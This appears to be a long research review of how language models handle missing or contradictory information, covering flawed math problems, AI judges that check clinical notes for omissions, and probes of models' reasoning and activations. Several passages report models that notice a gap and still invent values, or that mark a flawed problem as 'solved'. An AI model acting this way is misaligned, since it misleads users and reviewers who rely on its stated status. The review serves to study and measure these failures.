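Most models rarely rejected a sound problem. The exception was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download), which rejected 14 of the sound problems and only 10 of the flawed ones. It always gave the difficulty of calculating by hand as its reason, so its rejections were unrelated to the flaws. The other 13 models identified the actual flaw in 275 of their 279 rejections.

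Skill at mechanics did not ensure that a model would reject flawed problems. On a separate set of 25 sound problems, Opus 4.8 solved 19 and GPT-5.5 solved 16, but Opus 4.8 rejected only 7 of the flawed problems, while GPT-5.5 rejected 28.

Three recent models, Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5, missed 12 flawed problems between them, though all 12 responses described the flaw. In 11 cases, the model then solved a corrected version and reported the original as "solved". For example, Fable 5.1 wrote that the gauge reading was inconsistent with the rest of the problem, ignored it and calculated the lift. A program that reads only the final status would miss the flaw, which an engineer would find by reading the whole response.

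A model can ignore a contradictory gauge reading and still finish the calculation, but it can't finish James's problem without inventing the missing length. That might make a missing fact harder to overlook. *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026) gives an example consistent with this, in which a model was given a text with no price and asked how much money someone called Jones made. When the question added only that Jones was born in Ohio, the model replied that it could not determine the total. When the question added an invented price of $3, the model used it without comment and answered $42. This was not necessarily a mistake, since the price could reasonably be read as an assumption, but the example does show a model noticing a gap that it would otherwise have had to fill itself.

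Tong and colleagues' 274 problems do lack information. The best model in their published comparison was GPT-5, from 2025, which scored 20.07 out of 100. Eight other models scored between about 4 and 12. These scores are low, but a model can detect missing information in a larger share of problems than its score suggests. If GPT-5 had either refused or silently guessed on every problem, a score of 20 would mean that it refused about 40% of them. If it had never refused but sometimes stated an assumption, the same score would mean that it stated one on about 80% of them.

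A model may also decline a complete problem because it is too hard, as gpt-oss-120b did. *Beyond "I Don't Know"* (2026) tests whether models can distinguish a problem that is too hard from one that is missing a fact. It uses a model to rewrite a mathematics problem in two ways. One version has critical information removed, and the other is complete but much harder to solve without a calculator or a computer program. A model may be right to decline both, but it should give a different reason for each.

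### Prompts that mention the possibility of a gap

Many tests give the model a hint that a problem might be faulty, and this can make it abstain much more often. In *More Capable, Less Faithful*, Zoumpoulidi, Xiros and Paraskevopoulos (2026) gave six open-weight models 313 solvable mathematics problems and 1,102 variants with essential information removed or contradicted. When told only to solve the problem step by step, the two Qwen3 models abstained on about a quarter of the unsolvable variants, and most of the other four abstained on fewer. All six abstained much more often when the prompt allowed them to say that a problem was unsolvable.

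Tong and colleagues' results show a similar jump. Their Qwen3-8B model trained only on complete problems scored 8.84 out of 100 on a public set of unanswerable word problems. Any refusal, formula or question earns at least 50 points on a problem, so the model gave one of those responses to at most 18% of the problems. When told to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer, it did so on 74%.

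Such prompts can also make models refuse solvable problems. Two of the models that Zoumpoulidi and colleagues tested had extra training in French or Greek. When the prompt allowed for unsolvable problems, each model's correct abstentions rose most in the language of its extra training, but so did its refusals of solvable problems. But a prompt that Kirichenko and colleagues tested, which described when a model should abstain, raised abstention without significantly increasing the share of abstentions that were mistaken.

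The wording of an answer form can affect how often models reject flawed problems. In their main test, Yang and Wang did not warn the models about flaws, but required each response to end with "solved" or "cannot solve". They later retested four models with "flawed" in place of "cannot solve" and asked for the type of defect and a reason. Three of the four rejected significantly more of the impossible problems, but three of the four also solved fewer of the sound ones. Several capable models may have chosen "solved" partly because "cannot solve" is an odd label when a model has found a flaw and knows how to work around it.

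A user who leaves out a number by mistake doesn't hint that anything is missing, so results from plain prompts are the better guide to how often a model would catch the mistake.

### Grading by another model

Most of these scores depend on another model's judgement. The judge in *AbstentionBench* was Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that agreed with human labels on 88% of a sample. Suppose that it is wrong about 12% of abstentions and 12% of other responses. A model that truly abstains 10% of the time would then appear to abstain about 20% of the time:

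0.10 × 0.88 + 0.90 × 0.12 ≈ 0.20.

A model that truly abstains 90% of the time would appear to do so about 80% of the time. Such errors by the judge make models look more alike than they are, so they probably did not create the difference between reasoning and instruction-tuned models. They could have if the judge made more mistakes with one style of response than the other.

Some models also judged their own responses. GPT-4o was both the judge and one of the models tested in Fan and colleagues' study, and GPT-5 had both roles in Tong and colleagues' comparison. Human experts agreed with GPT-5's labels on about 98% of a sample of its own responses, so favouritism was probably not a serious problem there. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) reports that models can look more or less safe depending on whether the judge is a person or a model from the same company. Yang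 and Wang avoided using a model as judge for their main results by having a program read each response's final status and numbers, but they still used models to decide whether a response had mentioned the flaw.

### Problems that a reader could reasonably repair

Some incomplete problems have an obvious intended answer. One of Tong and colleagues' problems is adapted from a complete exercise, which defines [n] as the sum of the positive factors of n, so that [6] = 1 + 2 + 3 + 6 = 12, and asks for 11. Since [11] is 12 and the factors of 12 add up to 28, the answer is 28. The altered version defines [n] only for numbers less than 10, so [11] is strictly undefined. But many readers would assume the limit was a mistake, and a student who answered 28 would probably get full marks.

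The same test includes a contest in which Olivia answers ten questions and scores 29, but the problem doesn't say how many points a right or wrong answer is worth. No reader could guess the original rule, which was 5 points for a right answer and minus 2 for a wrong one. A model that answers "7" has either invented the rule or remembered it. This problem and the previous one count equally towards a model's score, although answering this one without mentioning the missing rule is much worse.

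*QuestBench* reduces this problem by discarding the originals that its human annotators found ambiguous or interpreted differently. Another approach is to ask several people whether each incomplete problem has an obvious repair, and to report separately on those that do. Tong and colleagues' scale ranks a bare refusal above an openly stated assumption, which is sensible for Olivia's contest but hard to justify for the exercise about factors.

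## Models reviewing a document for omissions

Anyone who tries to solve James's problem gets stuck because the sprint length is missing. A medical note that leaves out the patient's allergy still reads well, so its reader gets no such signal. Unlike the models in *AbsenceBench*, the reader also has no complete copy to compare it with. A transcript of the appointment is only a partial substitute, because a good note leaves out most of what was said. To find an omission, a reviewer has to work out which facts belong in the note and then check whether any are missing.

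Automated checks of AI-drafted notes usually use a second model, called a judge, to read the transcript and the note and flag problems. Fox and colleagues tested how well such judges find omissions.

### Notes with a known gap

The test needed notes that were complete to begin with, and such notes were hard to find. Public collections pair medical consultations with notes by clinicians. Fox and colleagues had models compare 98 of these notes with the consultation transcripts, and the models found at least one material discrepancy in every note. The average was 10.7 per note in one collection and 7.1 in the other, so a judge that flagged one of these notes could well be right.

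Fox and colleagues therefore made their own complete notes. A model listed the facts in each transcript, other models checked the list, and a model repaired the note until it matched the list. The researchers then had a model remove, add or alter one fact. Only 71 of 126 attempts to delete every trace of a fact passed a later check. Most of the others failed because the fact survived elsewhere in the note or the note no longer read naturally.

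The final test had 112 complete notes, 293 versions with an omission and 202 with a commission. Of the omissions, 150 left nothing of the fact, 86 left a fragment, and 57 left a full restatement elsewhere in the note. All the consultations involved actors or invented patients.

### Eight ways of asking

Fox and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-5.4, with reasoning turned off, as the judge and varied three things. They asked it to check either accuracy alone (whether the transcript supported everything in the note) or accuracy and completeness (also whether anything important was missing). The judge gave either a yes-or-no answer or a score from 0 to 10, and it answered either once or eight times, with the eight answers combined.

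| Judge checked | Answer | Times asked | Paired, commissions | Paired, omissions | Omissions detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Yes/no | 1 | 0.875 | 0.500 | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Accuracy | Yes/no | 8 | 0.904 | 0.509 | 9.6% | 7.4% |
| Accuracy | Score | 1 | 0.911 | 0.549 | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Accuracy | Score | 8 | 0.944 | 0.582 | 2.4% | 2.1% |
| Accuracy and completeness | Yes/no | 1 | 0.792 | 0.539 | 40.3% | 31.8% |
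| Accuracy and completeness | Yes/no | 8 | 0.869 | 0.591 | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Accuracy and completeness | Score | 1 | 0.895 | 0.585 | 4.7% | 5.7% |
| Accuracy and completeness | Score | 8 | 0.939 | 0.634 | 8.3% | 6.5% |

Paired discrimination was 0.79 to 0.94 on commissions and 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions, where guessing would score 0.5. Four of the eight judges were not instructed to look for missing information, so their poor results on omissions are unsurprising. But the four that were instructed to do so reached only 0.54 to 0.63. When one of these four gave each note a single score, the complete note and the one with the omission tied in 63% of pairs.

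The last two columns show how the judges perform in ordinary use, when they see one note at a time. Judges that answered yes or no about completeness raised too many false alarms to be useful, and judges that gave scores flagged very few notes, whether complete or not. Changing the threshold did not solve the problem. Fox and colleagues count a check as usable only if it flags at most 10% of complete notes, and within that limit the best of the scoring judges detected 8.3% of omissions.

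The result for errors of commission also held on medical texts from outside the study, in which physicians had labelled the errors. The best of the eight judges caught 51.3% of those errors at a 10% false-alarm rate. The omission results have no similar outside check.

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did better than GPT-5.4. When the prompt asked about accuracy and completeness and called for a single score, Gemini detected 19.9% of omissions with a false alarm rate of 2.1%, while GPT-5.4 detected 4.7% with a false alarm rate of 5.7%. Gemini's paired discrimination was still much higher on commissions (0.961) than on omissions (0.683). Its reasoning can't be turned off entirely, which may explain some of its advantage. So the finding that judges are useless on single notes applies to GPT-5.4 without reasoning, but the gap between commissions and omissions appears in both models.

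### Wording, voting and prompt optimisation

Most changes to the prompt had little effect, as the table shows. Asking about completeness and asking for a score each raised paired discrimination on omissions by 0.05 on average. Asking eight times added less than 0.04.

Fox and colleagues also edited the prompt of a judge that their own company uses, which includes the line "Omissions are NOT errors". With the original prompt, the judge detected 16.4% of omissions. Deleting the exclusion reduced this to 13.1%, and adding an instruction to report important omissions raised it to 25.6%. The false-alarm rate was 12.1% in all three cases. Telling a judge to look for omissions evidently helps more than removing an instruction to ignore them, though the best version still missed about three quarters of the omissions.

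The researchers then used a program called GEPA to search for a better prompt. GEPA runs a prompt on examples, has a model read an account of the mistakes and rewrite the prompt, and keeps the new version if it scores higher. In the main search, GEPA used 45 consultations to generate rewrites and 20 others to decide which to keep. Fox and colleagues then tested the winning prompts on 47 consultations that the search had never used. Rewriting the best judge's prompt improved its score by 0.004, far less than the usual variation between runs. Another rewrite, for a judge that checks facts one at a time, scored 5.2 points higher than the original on the 20 consultations but 2.3 points lower on the 47.

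The winning prompt from an earlier search told the judge to list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note. At first this prompt was useless, with a detection rate of 23.0% and a false alarm rate of 21.9%. But GPT-5.4 had no room to follow the instruction, because its reasoning was off and its answer was limited to 1,024 tokens.

### Listing the facts and checking each one

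"Is anything missing?" gives a judge nothing in particular to look for. "Does the note record the clindamycin allergy?" is a presence check, and models are good at those. Fox and colleagues built a series of model calls, which they call a pipeline, to turn the first kind of question into many of the second:

1. A model reads the transcript and lists the clinically important facts, about 39 per consultation. It does not see the note, so the note's gaps can't influence the list.
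2. A second model removes duplicates and facts that the transcript doesn't support, which leaves about 38. It grades each remaining fact as critical, supporting or peripheral.
3. A third model receives the note and the list, without the grades, and marks each fact as fully present, partly present or absent.
4. The second model looks again for any fact marked absent. It can overturn the verdict only by quoting the words in the note that contain the fact.
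5. The pipeline flags the note if a critical fact is still absent.

On the full test, the method detected 24.6% of the omissions (72 of 293) and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the complete notes (3 of 112). It detected 39.7% of the omissions graded critical. Each flag identifies the missing fact, so a clinician can check it without rereading the whole transcript.

The last step, flagging a note if any critical fact is absent, detected more omissions than flagging notes that covered a low share of the facts. On the 47 consultations set aside for testing, it detected 20.6% of omissions, compared with 7.6% for the share-based rule, using the same verdicts and with the same 2.1% false-alarm rate. One missing fact in 38 hardly changes the share covered, which averaged 95.3% for complete notes and 92.9% for notes with an omission. Flagging absent supporting facts as well would have raised detection on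 the full test to 59.0%, but would also have flagged 35.7% of complete notes.

When Fox and colleagues gave the list to an ordinary judge and asked for a single score, paired discrimination on omissions rose from 0.570 to 0.634. A simpler pipeline, which skips the grading and checks each fact separately, reached 0.786 on the same pairs. So the list accounts for roughly a third of the improvement, and checking each fact separately accounts for the rest.

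The second method uses the prompt from GEPA's earlier search, now with reasoning set to high and a limit of 12,000 tokens. One call does both the listing and the checking and returns a score out of 10. Complete notes nearly always scored exactly 10, so Fox and colleagues flagged any note that scored lower. With a majority vote over three runs, the method detected 36.9% of omissions and 58.9% of the critical ones, with a false alarm rate of 6.2%. Because the flag is only a low score, a clinician would know to recheck the note but not where to look.

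It also costs $0.046 per note, compared with $0.45 for the pipeline. That price seems to cover only one run, though, and the 36.9% detection rate depends on three. Single runs detected slightly more, 38.6% to 41.0%, with false-alarm rates between 6.2% and 9.8%.

### How much of the gain comes from reasoning

The second method changed the prompt and the reasoning budget together, so Fox and colleagues tested several prompts with the same budget to separate the two effects. The table shows paired discrimination on omissions in the 47 test consultations.

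| Prompt | No reasoning | High reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Score for accuracy and completeness | 0.570 | 0.670 |
| The same, with the list of facts | 0.634 | 0.699 |
| Hand-written omission prompt with eight examples | 0.635 | 0.649 |
| GEPA's list-and-check prompt | 0.546 | 0.669 |

With reasoning, the ordinary prompt did as well as GEPA's. GEPA's prompt may therefore be better only because it gives complete notes a perfect 10, which makes a usable threshold easy to find. Fox and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether the ordinary prompt would do the same if given a budget.

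When any score below 10 counted as a flag, Gemini with the ordinary prompt and only minimal reasoning detected 44.9% of omissions, with a false alarm rate of 9.6%. This suggests that a capable model allowed some reasoning may not need special instructions to reach this level of detection. Fox and colleagues give the result little weight because it depends on complete notes scoring exactly 10, which may not happen elsewhere, but their second method depends on the same thing.

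The case for separate presence checks is stronger. The simpler pipeline scored 0.786 without reasoning during the fact checks, and no single-call prompt matched it, even with both the list and a large budget. On Gemini, the two versions of the pipeline scored 0.798 and 0.824, compared with 0.668 for the ordinary prompt. Reasoning also improved detection of commissions, so it did not close the gap between omissions and commissions.

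### The omission that both methods miss

Clinicians often record a fact twice, for example as an examination finding and again in the reasoning behind a diagnosis. If the first mention is missing, a search still finds the fact. The pipeline caught none of the 57 omissions of this kind. The GEPA prompt caught 4 (7.0%), about the same as its false-alarm rate, compared with 53.3% of omissions that left no trace and 27.9% of those that left a fragment.

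In 61 of the pairs Fox and colleagues built, the note still contains the fact, so one could object that nothing was omitted. They reply that in 55 of the 61, the surviving mention was under a different heading, where a reader who consulted only the relevant section would miss it. But in 37 of the 61, it was in the assessment and plan, where a reader would probably look. Many of these cases seem closer to poor organisation than to missing information. Without them, the detection rates would be 30.5% for the pipeline and 44.1% for the GEPA prompt.

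Fox and colleagues suggest that a checker might catch these cases by looking for each fact in the section where it belongs, but they have not tried it.

### What a flag is worth in use

How far a clinician can trust a flag depends on how common omissions are. If b is the share of notes with an omission, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, then

share of flags that are right = b × d / (b × d + (1 − b) × f).

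The table applies this to 1,000 notes, using the GEPA prompt's 36.9% detection and 6.2% false alarms.

| Notes with an omission | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 (5%) | 18 | 59 | 24% |
| 200 (20%) | 74 | 50 | 60% |

At the lower rate, a clinician who checked the flagged notes would find nothing missing in about three out of four. At the higher rate, most flags would be right, but 126 notes with an omission would get no flag. About 14% of the unflagged notes would then be incomplete, compared with 20% of all notes, so a note without a flag is only slightly more likely to be complete. The pipeline's flags would be right more often (32% of the time at the lower rate and 69% at the higher), but it would miss more omissions.

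The false-alarm rate is based on only 7 flags on 112 notes, so the true rate could plausibly be from 3.1% to 12.3%. At the higher rate of omissions, between 43% and 75% of flags would then be correct.

Real rates of omission seem to be nearer 20% than 5%. In a companion study, *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 consultations through three commercial AI scribes and examined the 565 resulting notes. A model proposed possible errors, and two models then tried to refute each one that seemed important. At least one omission survived this process in 15.4% of the notes. Fox and colleagues compare this with *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026), a trial in which physicians reported accidental omissions in 18% of notes. The trial's 31 physicians used a scribe for 7,545 notes over two months and rated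 356 of them. If 15.4% of notes had omissions, 52% of the GEPA prompt's flags would be right. At 18%, the figure would be 57%.

Both rates depend on what counts as an error. In a sample of the errors proposed in the companion study, the models upheld 9.3% under the strict instruction to refute whatever they defensibly could, and 79.0% under a lenient instruction.

The detection and false-alarm rates also change on real notes. Fox and colleagues tried both methods on the 87 scribe notes with a verified omission and 174 with no verified error. The GEPA prompt flagged 85.1% of the first group and 44.2% of the second. If 15.4% of a clinic's notes had an omission, it would flag half of all notes, and only 26% of its flags would be right. Lowering the threshold to flag only scores below 8 gave a 32.2% detection rate and a 5.2% false-alarm rate. At the same omission rate, about 53% of those flags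 would be right. But Fox and colleagues found that threshold using the same notes, so it might work less well on new ones.

Some of these false alarms are probably real omissions that the companion study missed or considered too minor. Even so, a clinic could not adopt the published threshold without first collecting notes it knows to be complete and seeing how the judge scores them.

### Objections to the clinical study

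The pipeline works much like the process that built the test. In both, the same model, Claude Opus 5, lists facts from the transcript. The pipeline might therefore do well because it looks for exactly the facts that the test is likely to remove.

Fox and colleagues partly address this with a deliberately simple checker that had its own prompts and used GPT-5.4 to write the list of facts. Its score for how many facts a note covered reached 0.801 in paired discrimination on the same notes, as good as the pipeline, so neither the shared model nor the shared prompts explain the result. On consultations with fact lists written by people, the extraction process recovered 646 of 650 facts, which is good evidence that the lists are accurate. It does not show that a clinician would want all those facts in a note, and they regard the lack of independent clinical labels as the test's main unresolved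 problem.

A physician also reviewed ten notes on which the pipeline and the best ordinary judge disagreed, without being told which verdict came from which. The physician sided with the pipeline every time, but was the paper's lead author, and ten notes is a small sample. The same physician agreed at first with only one of ten "critical" grades that had triggered a flag, and with six after looking at the context again, although all ten facts seemed clinically material.

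The resemblance probably did more to lower the false-alarm rate than to raise detection. The complete notes had been repaired to contain the listed facts, so a checker with a similar list would find little to flag. The pipeline's false-alarm rate was 22.4% on the scribe notes, which nobody had repaired, compared with 2.7% on the repaired notes. It flagged 45 of the 87 notes with a verified omission. Somewhat reassuringly, in 34 of those 45 it named the fact that the companion study had found missing, according to an automatic comparison of the wording.

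All four authors work at Composo, a company that sells tools for evaluating AI, and they designed the pipeline themselves, so independent replication would be useful. However, they released their prompts, test notes and judgements, and they report results that don't favour their products. The judge their company uses performed close to chance on omissions, and a cheap single prompt detected more than their pipeline did.

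The researchers chose the flagging rules for both methods after seeing some of the results, which could have made the methods look better than they are. This doesn't seem to have happened for the pipeline, because it detected 27.8% of the 162 omissions that weren't used to choose the rules, slightly more than its overall rate.

Most of the judges ran without reasoning, which is a more serious limit on the headline result. Fox and colleagues chose this setting to reflect the cost and speed that real applications require, so the table of eight judges is a fair description of cheap automated checks but a poor guide to what models can do. GPT-5.4 was also older than GPT-5.5, which the study used to audit the fact lists, and the study included none of the leading models of late 2026.

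### Answer keys, where there is no transcript

A checker can take its list of facts from a transcript. Chen and colleagues studied reviewers that often have no such source. The researchers gave models a short definition and an answer key meant to list every English word with that meaning. Some keys were correct, some had two wrong words added, and some had two right words removed. The models had to say which words to remove and which to add.

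| Model | Wrong words caught | Missing words found | Wrong additions per correct key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 70.6% | 10.0% | 1.10 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 86.0% | 14.8% | 1.18 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 86.0% | 37.5% | 5.46 |

The largest model found more of the missing words, but mainly by suggesting far more words. With two words missing from each key, its 37.5% success rate means it found an average of 0.75 words per key. If it made as many wrong additions to incomplete keys as to correct ones, only about one in eight of its suggestions was right, compared with one in five for the 14B model. These figures somewhat understate the models' performance, because the dictionary behind the keys is itself incomplete and some "wrong" additions were probably good synonyms.

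Chen and colleagues removed that problem in a second version, with GPT-5.1 as the reviewer. The key now listed which of 15 displayed words met a simple rule, such as having a double letter. GPT-5.1 found 63.6% of the missing words, but it also suggested additions to 54.4% of the correct keys. A suggested addition was therefore a poor sign that a key was incomplete, even though GPT-5.1 only had to check 15 words against the rule.

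This failure probably comes from the procedure the models used, because they could apply such rules when asked in another way. Three Qwen models that were poor at listing the qualifying words wrote nearly perfect short programs to pick them out. GPT-5.1 also became nearly perfect at listing them when it could reason first. Both methods went through the words one at a time, as the pipeline does with clinical facts.

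The same approach did not work without a source for the list. Chen and colleagues had Qwen models propose synonyms ten times, pooled the suggestions, and had the same model check each one. The pools contained at most 55% of the right words, and the model accepted many wrong ones when checking. The final lists were no better overall than a single attempt. Checking whether each listed item is present can help a reviewer only if the missing item is on the list, and getting it there is much easier when it appears somewhere in a transcript.

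Repeated review could make omissions a larger share of the errors in an answer key if reviewers remove wrong entries but rarely find missing ones. Chen and colleagues saw this pattern in a system that wrote school test questions, where faulty keys had 316 omissions and 33 wrong inclusions. However, the model that diagnosed these faults was unreliable. When it graded the same items again, it repeated only a quarter of its failing verdicts on questions of this type.

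### Physicians reviewing AI drafts

Fox and colleagues cite one study suggesting that people, unlike the models, are about as good at catching omissions as errors. In that study, Biro and colleagues (2025) planted errors in AI-drafted messages to patients and had physicians review them. The physicians caught about a quarter to a third of the omissions and about the same share of the objective errors.

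This is only weak evidence of a difference between people and models. The physicians reviewed short messages rather than consultation notes, and had no source document to check them against. Fox and colleagues did not test physicians on their own notes, and they call the comparison only indicative.

The physicians were also not especially good at finding omissions. Their detection rate was about the same as that of the two repaired methods, which caught 24.6% and 36.9%. When asked once for a score on accuracy and completeness, GPT-5.4 caught 58.7% of commissions (false statements) and 4.7% of omissions. If the results are comparable at all, they suggest that the model was better than physicians at finding false statements but worse at finding omissions.

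Physicians may do better when they have the source. Fox and colleagues mention another study in which clinicians with the original document found 50.4% of omissions. Having the document might help them even more with false statements, which they could look up one by one, and people might then show the same gap as models. Adults comparing two table settings did find additions more easily than deletions.

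## What models register but do not say

If a model answers "540 metres" to James's problem without the sprint length, it may have missed the gap, or it may have registered the gap and answered anyway. If it missed the gap, it has to get better at finding gaps; otherwise, it only has to act on what it has already worked out. Researchers have tried to tell which happened by reading the model's written reasoning, interrupting that reasoning, and examining the model's activations.

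### Doubts in the written reasoning

Huang, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Solving Math Quiz*, made incomplete problems by removing either a premise or the question. One original problem is to convert a bicycle's speed from 20 feet per minute to inches per second. Removing the premise leaves out the 20 feet per minute, and removing the question leaves only a statement of the bicycle's speed.

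They then had another model read the reasoning in cases where a model failed to ask for what was missing. They could do this only for DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-Plus, because the other models they tested don't reveal their reasoning. When a premise was missing, the model recognised in its reasoning that it needed to ask in about 20% of failures (19% to 28%, depending on the model and the prompt). In one case, the model concluded in its reasoning that "the best approach here is to request more details" and even drafted a question, but then answered ±2.

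The 20% figure depends on a narrow definition. In about three quarters of the same failures, the reasoning dealt with the gap, for instance by assuming a value for the missing premise. The judge also read only the first ten steps of long reasoning, so it may have missed later doubts. When the question was missing, the reasoning recognised the need to ask in under 5% of failures and nearly always made up a question instead.

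Gu and colleagues' results allow a similar calculation. Besides Qwen3, they tested a smaller model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, which recognised the gap in 45.3% of cases and abstained in 18.6%. Five people checked 200 of the abstentions and found that the model had explicitly recognised the gap in every one. So Qwen3 recognised the gap without abstaining in 31.8% of cases and the smaller model in 26.7%, which is 40% and 33% of the cases where they failed to abstain. These shares are probably higher than Huang and colleagues' 20% because Gu and colleagues counted any recognition that information was missing, not only a recognised need to ask.

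When models recognise that information is missing, they seem to do so early in their reasoning. Tsvilodub and colleagues had a second model mark each sentence that mentioned missing information, and found that the first such sentence came within about the first quarter of the reasoning. The models carried on despite an instruction in the prompt to stop as soon as they found that information was missing.

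Models may recognize that information is missing later than measured, because a single wrongly marked sentence is enough to make recognition appear earlier. The marking model had a balanced accuracy of 0.87, the average of its accuracy on sentences that mention missing information and on those that don't. If it wrongly marked 13% of the sentences that don't mention missing information, it would mark at least one of the first ten such sentences in about 75% of cases.

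A passing doubt is also weaker evidence than a settled conclusion, because reasoning models often question a problem and then find the fact they thought was missing. To interpret these figures, we would need to know how often the same models express such doubts about complete problems.

### Interrupting the model

In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, Liu, Liu and colleagues tested five small reasoning models on altered mathematics problems, only some of which lacked information. The prompt forbade extra assumptions and told the models to reply "I don't know", with a reason, if a problem was unsolvable. The responses were of three kinds:

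- **Correct abstention.** The model says that it doesn't know.
- **Hallucinated answer.** The model invents what it needs. For example, one model worked out a shopper's savings using a $9.99 handling charge that the problem never mentioned.
- **Cognitive fixation.** The model is still reasoning when it reaches the limit of 10,000 tokens. One model had to evaluate an expression containing an undefined operation, wrote that the problem might lack information, and went on to wonder whether the operation was associative.

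On a test set of 284 unanswerable problems, the weakest model, R1-Distill-Llama-8B, abstained on 16.9%, invented an answer to 27.8% and never finished on 55.3%. Even for the best model, Qwen3-14B, unfinished responses (27.8%) outnumbered invented answers (17.9%). Invented answers were therefore a minority of the failures on these problems, though they made up most of the failures on an easier set of word problems.

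To find out what the models had registered, Liu and colleagues interrupted the failed responses and asked for an immediate final answer. They interrupted at the word "wait" when the reasoning was unfinished, and at paragraph breaks when it led to an invented answer. When interrupted, the models could reply "I don't know" in more than half of the unfinished cases. For invented answers, the share was smaller but rose with model size.

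Long reasoning has many stops, so chance could account for some of these replies. If a model had a 5% chance of replying "I don't know" at each of 20 stops, it would do so at least once in 64% of cases. Because such a short reply might be random, Liu and colleagues also asked the model at each stop to explain why the problem was unanswerable. A second model judged each explanation against one written by GPT-4o, and a high percentage of the failed responses yielded a correct explanation.

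But a model asked to explain why a problem is unanswerable may find the flaw only because the request implies there is one, much as GPT-4o could often pick out the right missing fact from a list of questions. A correct explanation is good evidence that the model can find the flaw, but not that it had found it before the interruption. Making the same request about sound problems would show how often it leads models to invent a flaw.

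Liu and colleagues also found that models chose "I don't know" at fewer stops, and with lower probability, in responses that failed than in those that ended in abstention. They conclude that the models often recognise that a problem is unanswerable but lack the confidence to act on it. The models may instead have registered the flaw only weakly, or only some of the time, in the responses that failed.

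### Reading the activations

A linear probe tests whether a model's activations contain a particular piece of information. Researchers run the model on many problems labelled "answerable" or "unanswerable" and record thousands of activations for each. They then train a simple formula to predict the label, without changing the model. The formula multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results to get a score z, and converts the score into a probability:

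p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

With only two activations, 1.5 and 0.5, and weights of 2 and −1, z would be 2.5 and the probe would give a 92% probability that the problem is unanswerable. The probe should be judged by how well it works on problems it was not trained on.

Slobodkin and colleagues showed in 2023 that this works for questions about a passage of text. Their probes separated questions the passage answered from questions it didn't, and the same signal carried over to other sets of questions, according to *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (Xiros, Zoumpoulidi and Paraskevopoulos, 2026).

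Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained a small model from scratch on artificial school math problems about linked quantities, such as how many backpacks each classroom has. At each step of a solution, a probe predicted whether the model had everything it needed to compute a given quantity next. The probe was about 99% accurate, even for quantities that the solution didn't need. A model that tracks this has the information it would need to register that James's distance can't be computed, but every problem in the study was complete, so the study didn't test this.

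Ye and colleagues also examined the first mistake in each wrong solution, where the model computed a quantity too soon. The probe's accuracy fell to between 57% and 77% at these points, so they attribute many of the mistakes to errors in the model's internal record of what it could compute. But at that accuracy, the probe still correctly indicated in more than half of the cases that the quantity was not ready, and the model computed it anyway.

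Liu and colleagues trained their probes on activations from the models' reasoning about 2,000 pairs of answerable and unanswerable problems. The probes became more accurate as the reasoning went on, and most exceeded 0.8 by the end. They also worked on a second set of problems that they had not been trained on.

The rise in accuracy is less informative than it looks, because the activations came from text the model was writing. If the model has just written that a value is missing, a probe may be detecting those words. The result could then add little to what reading the reasoning would show.

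### What a probe might be detecting

Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, avoided this difficulty by probing the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. They tested six models with 8 to 31 billion parameters and measured the probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe gives a random unanswerable question a higher score than a random answerable one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5. When they trained and tested probes on the same kind of question, each model's average AUROC was between 0.94 and 0.98.

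A probe could do this well by picking up traces of how researchers made the questions. Kamiński and colleagues therefore trained a second classifier that had no access to the model and used only the frequencies of words in the question. The comparison came out differently for different kinds of question:

| Material | Word-frequency classifier | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Closely matched mathematics problems | No better than guessing | Far better |
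| Questions that nobody can answer | 0.94 | About 0.995 on one set |
| Conversations that reveal a task piece by piece | 0.91 | 0.93 |

The mathematics result is good evidence that the activations contain more than a word count. Probes trained on one set of mathematics problems also scored 0.77 to 0.97 on another, which would be unlikely if they had learned only the quirks of one editing method.

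Besides word counts, a probe might be detecting whether a problem is familiar. Many altered problems are based on well-known competition questions that a model may have seen in training, while the altered versions are new to it. Researchers could test this by making small changes that leave a problem solvable, such as changing a number or deleting an unnecessary fact, and checking whether the probe wrongly classifies the result as unanswerable.

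The results on conversations are a reason not to assume that models have one general signal for missing information. In each conversation, the user disclosed one requirement of a task at a time, and the probe had to classify whether the information so far was enough. Word frequencies worked almost as well as a probe trained on these conversations. When Kamiński and colleagues compared only conversations that had reached the same turn, both scored roughly 0.8. Probes trained on single questions did much worse. In the middle and later layers, where they had worked best on single questions, they were at or below chance for three of the four models tested. In most conversations, they would have classified the information as complete one or two turns too early.

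Xiros and colleagues used two probes to distinguish what a model registers about a problem from how it responds. One predicted whether the problem was solvable, a signal they call the model's "knowledge", and the other predicted whether the response would treat it as solvable. They tested seven models with 4 to 31 billion parameters on problems with information removed or contradicted. The first probe had an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.87 and the second 0.83 to 0.94. In the reasoning models, the first signal was present from the start of the reasoning and stayed fairly level, while the second grew stronger as the model approached its answer.

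Abstentions and invented answers differed more on the second probe than on the first. A hint that the problem might be unsolvable also mainly changed the second probe's verdict. For one version of Gemma 4, the hint reversed only the second probe's verdict in 34.6% of cases and only the first probe's in 6.6%. Xiros and colleagues conclude that hints mostly change what a model says about a problem, not what it has registered.

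The design favours that conclusion. The researchers trained each probe on responses to several prompts together. Whether a problem is solvable doesn't depend on the prompt, so the solvability probe was trained to give the same answer with or without a hint. The model's verdict changes with the prompt, so the verdict probe was trained to track those changes. Some of the difference between the two probes would therefore appear even if hints also changed what the model registered.

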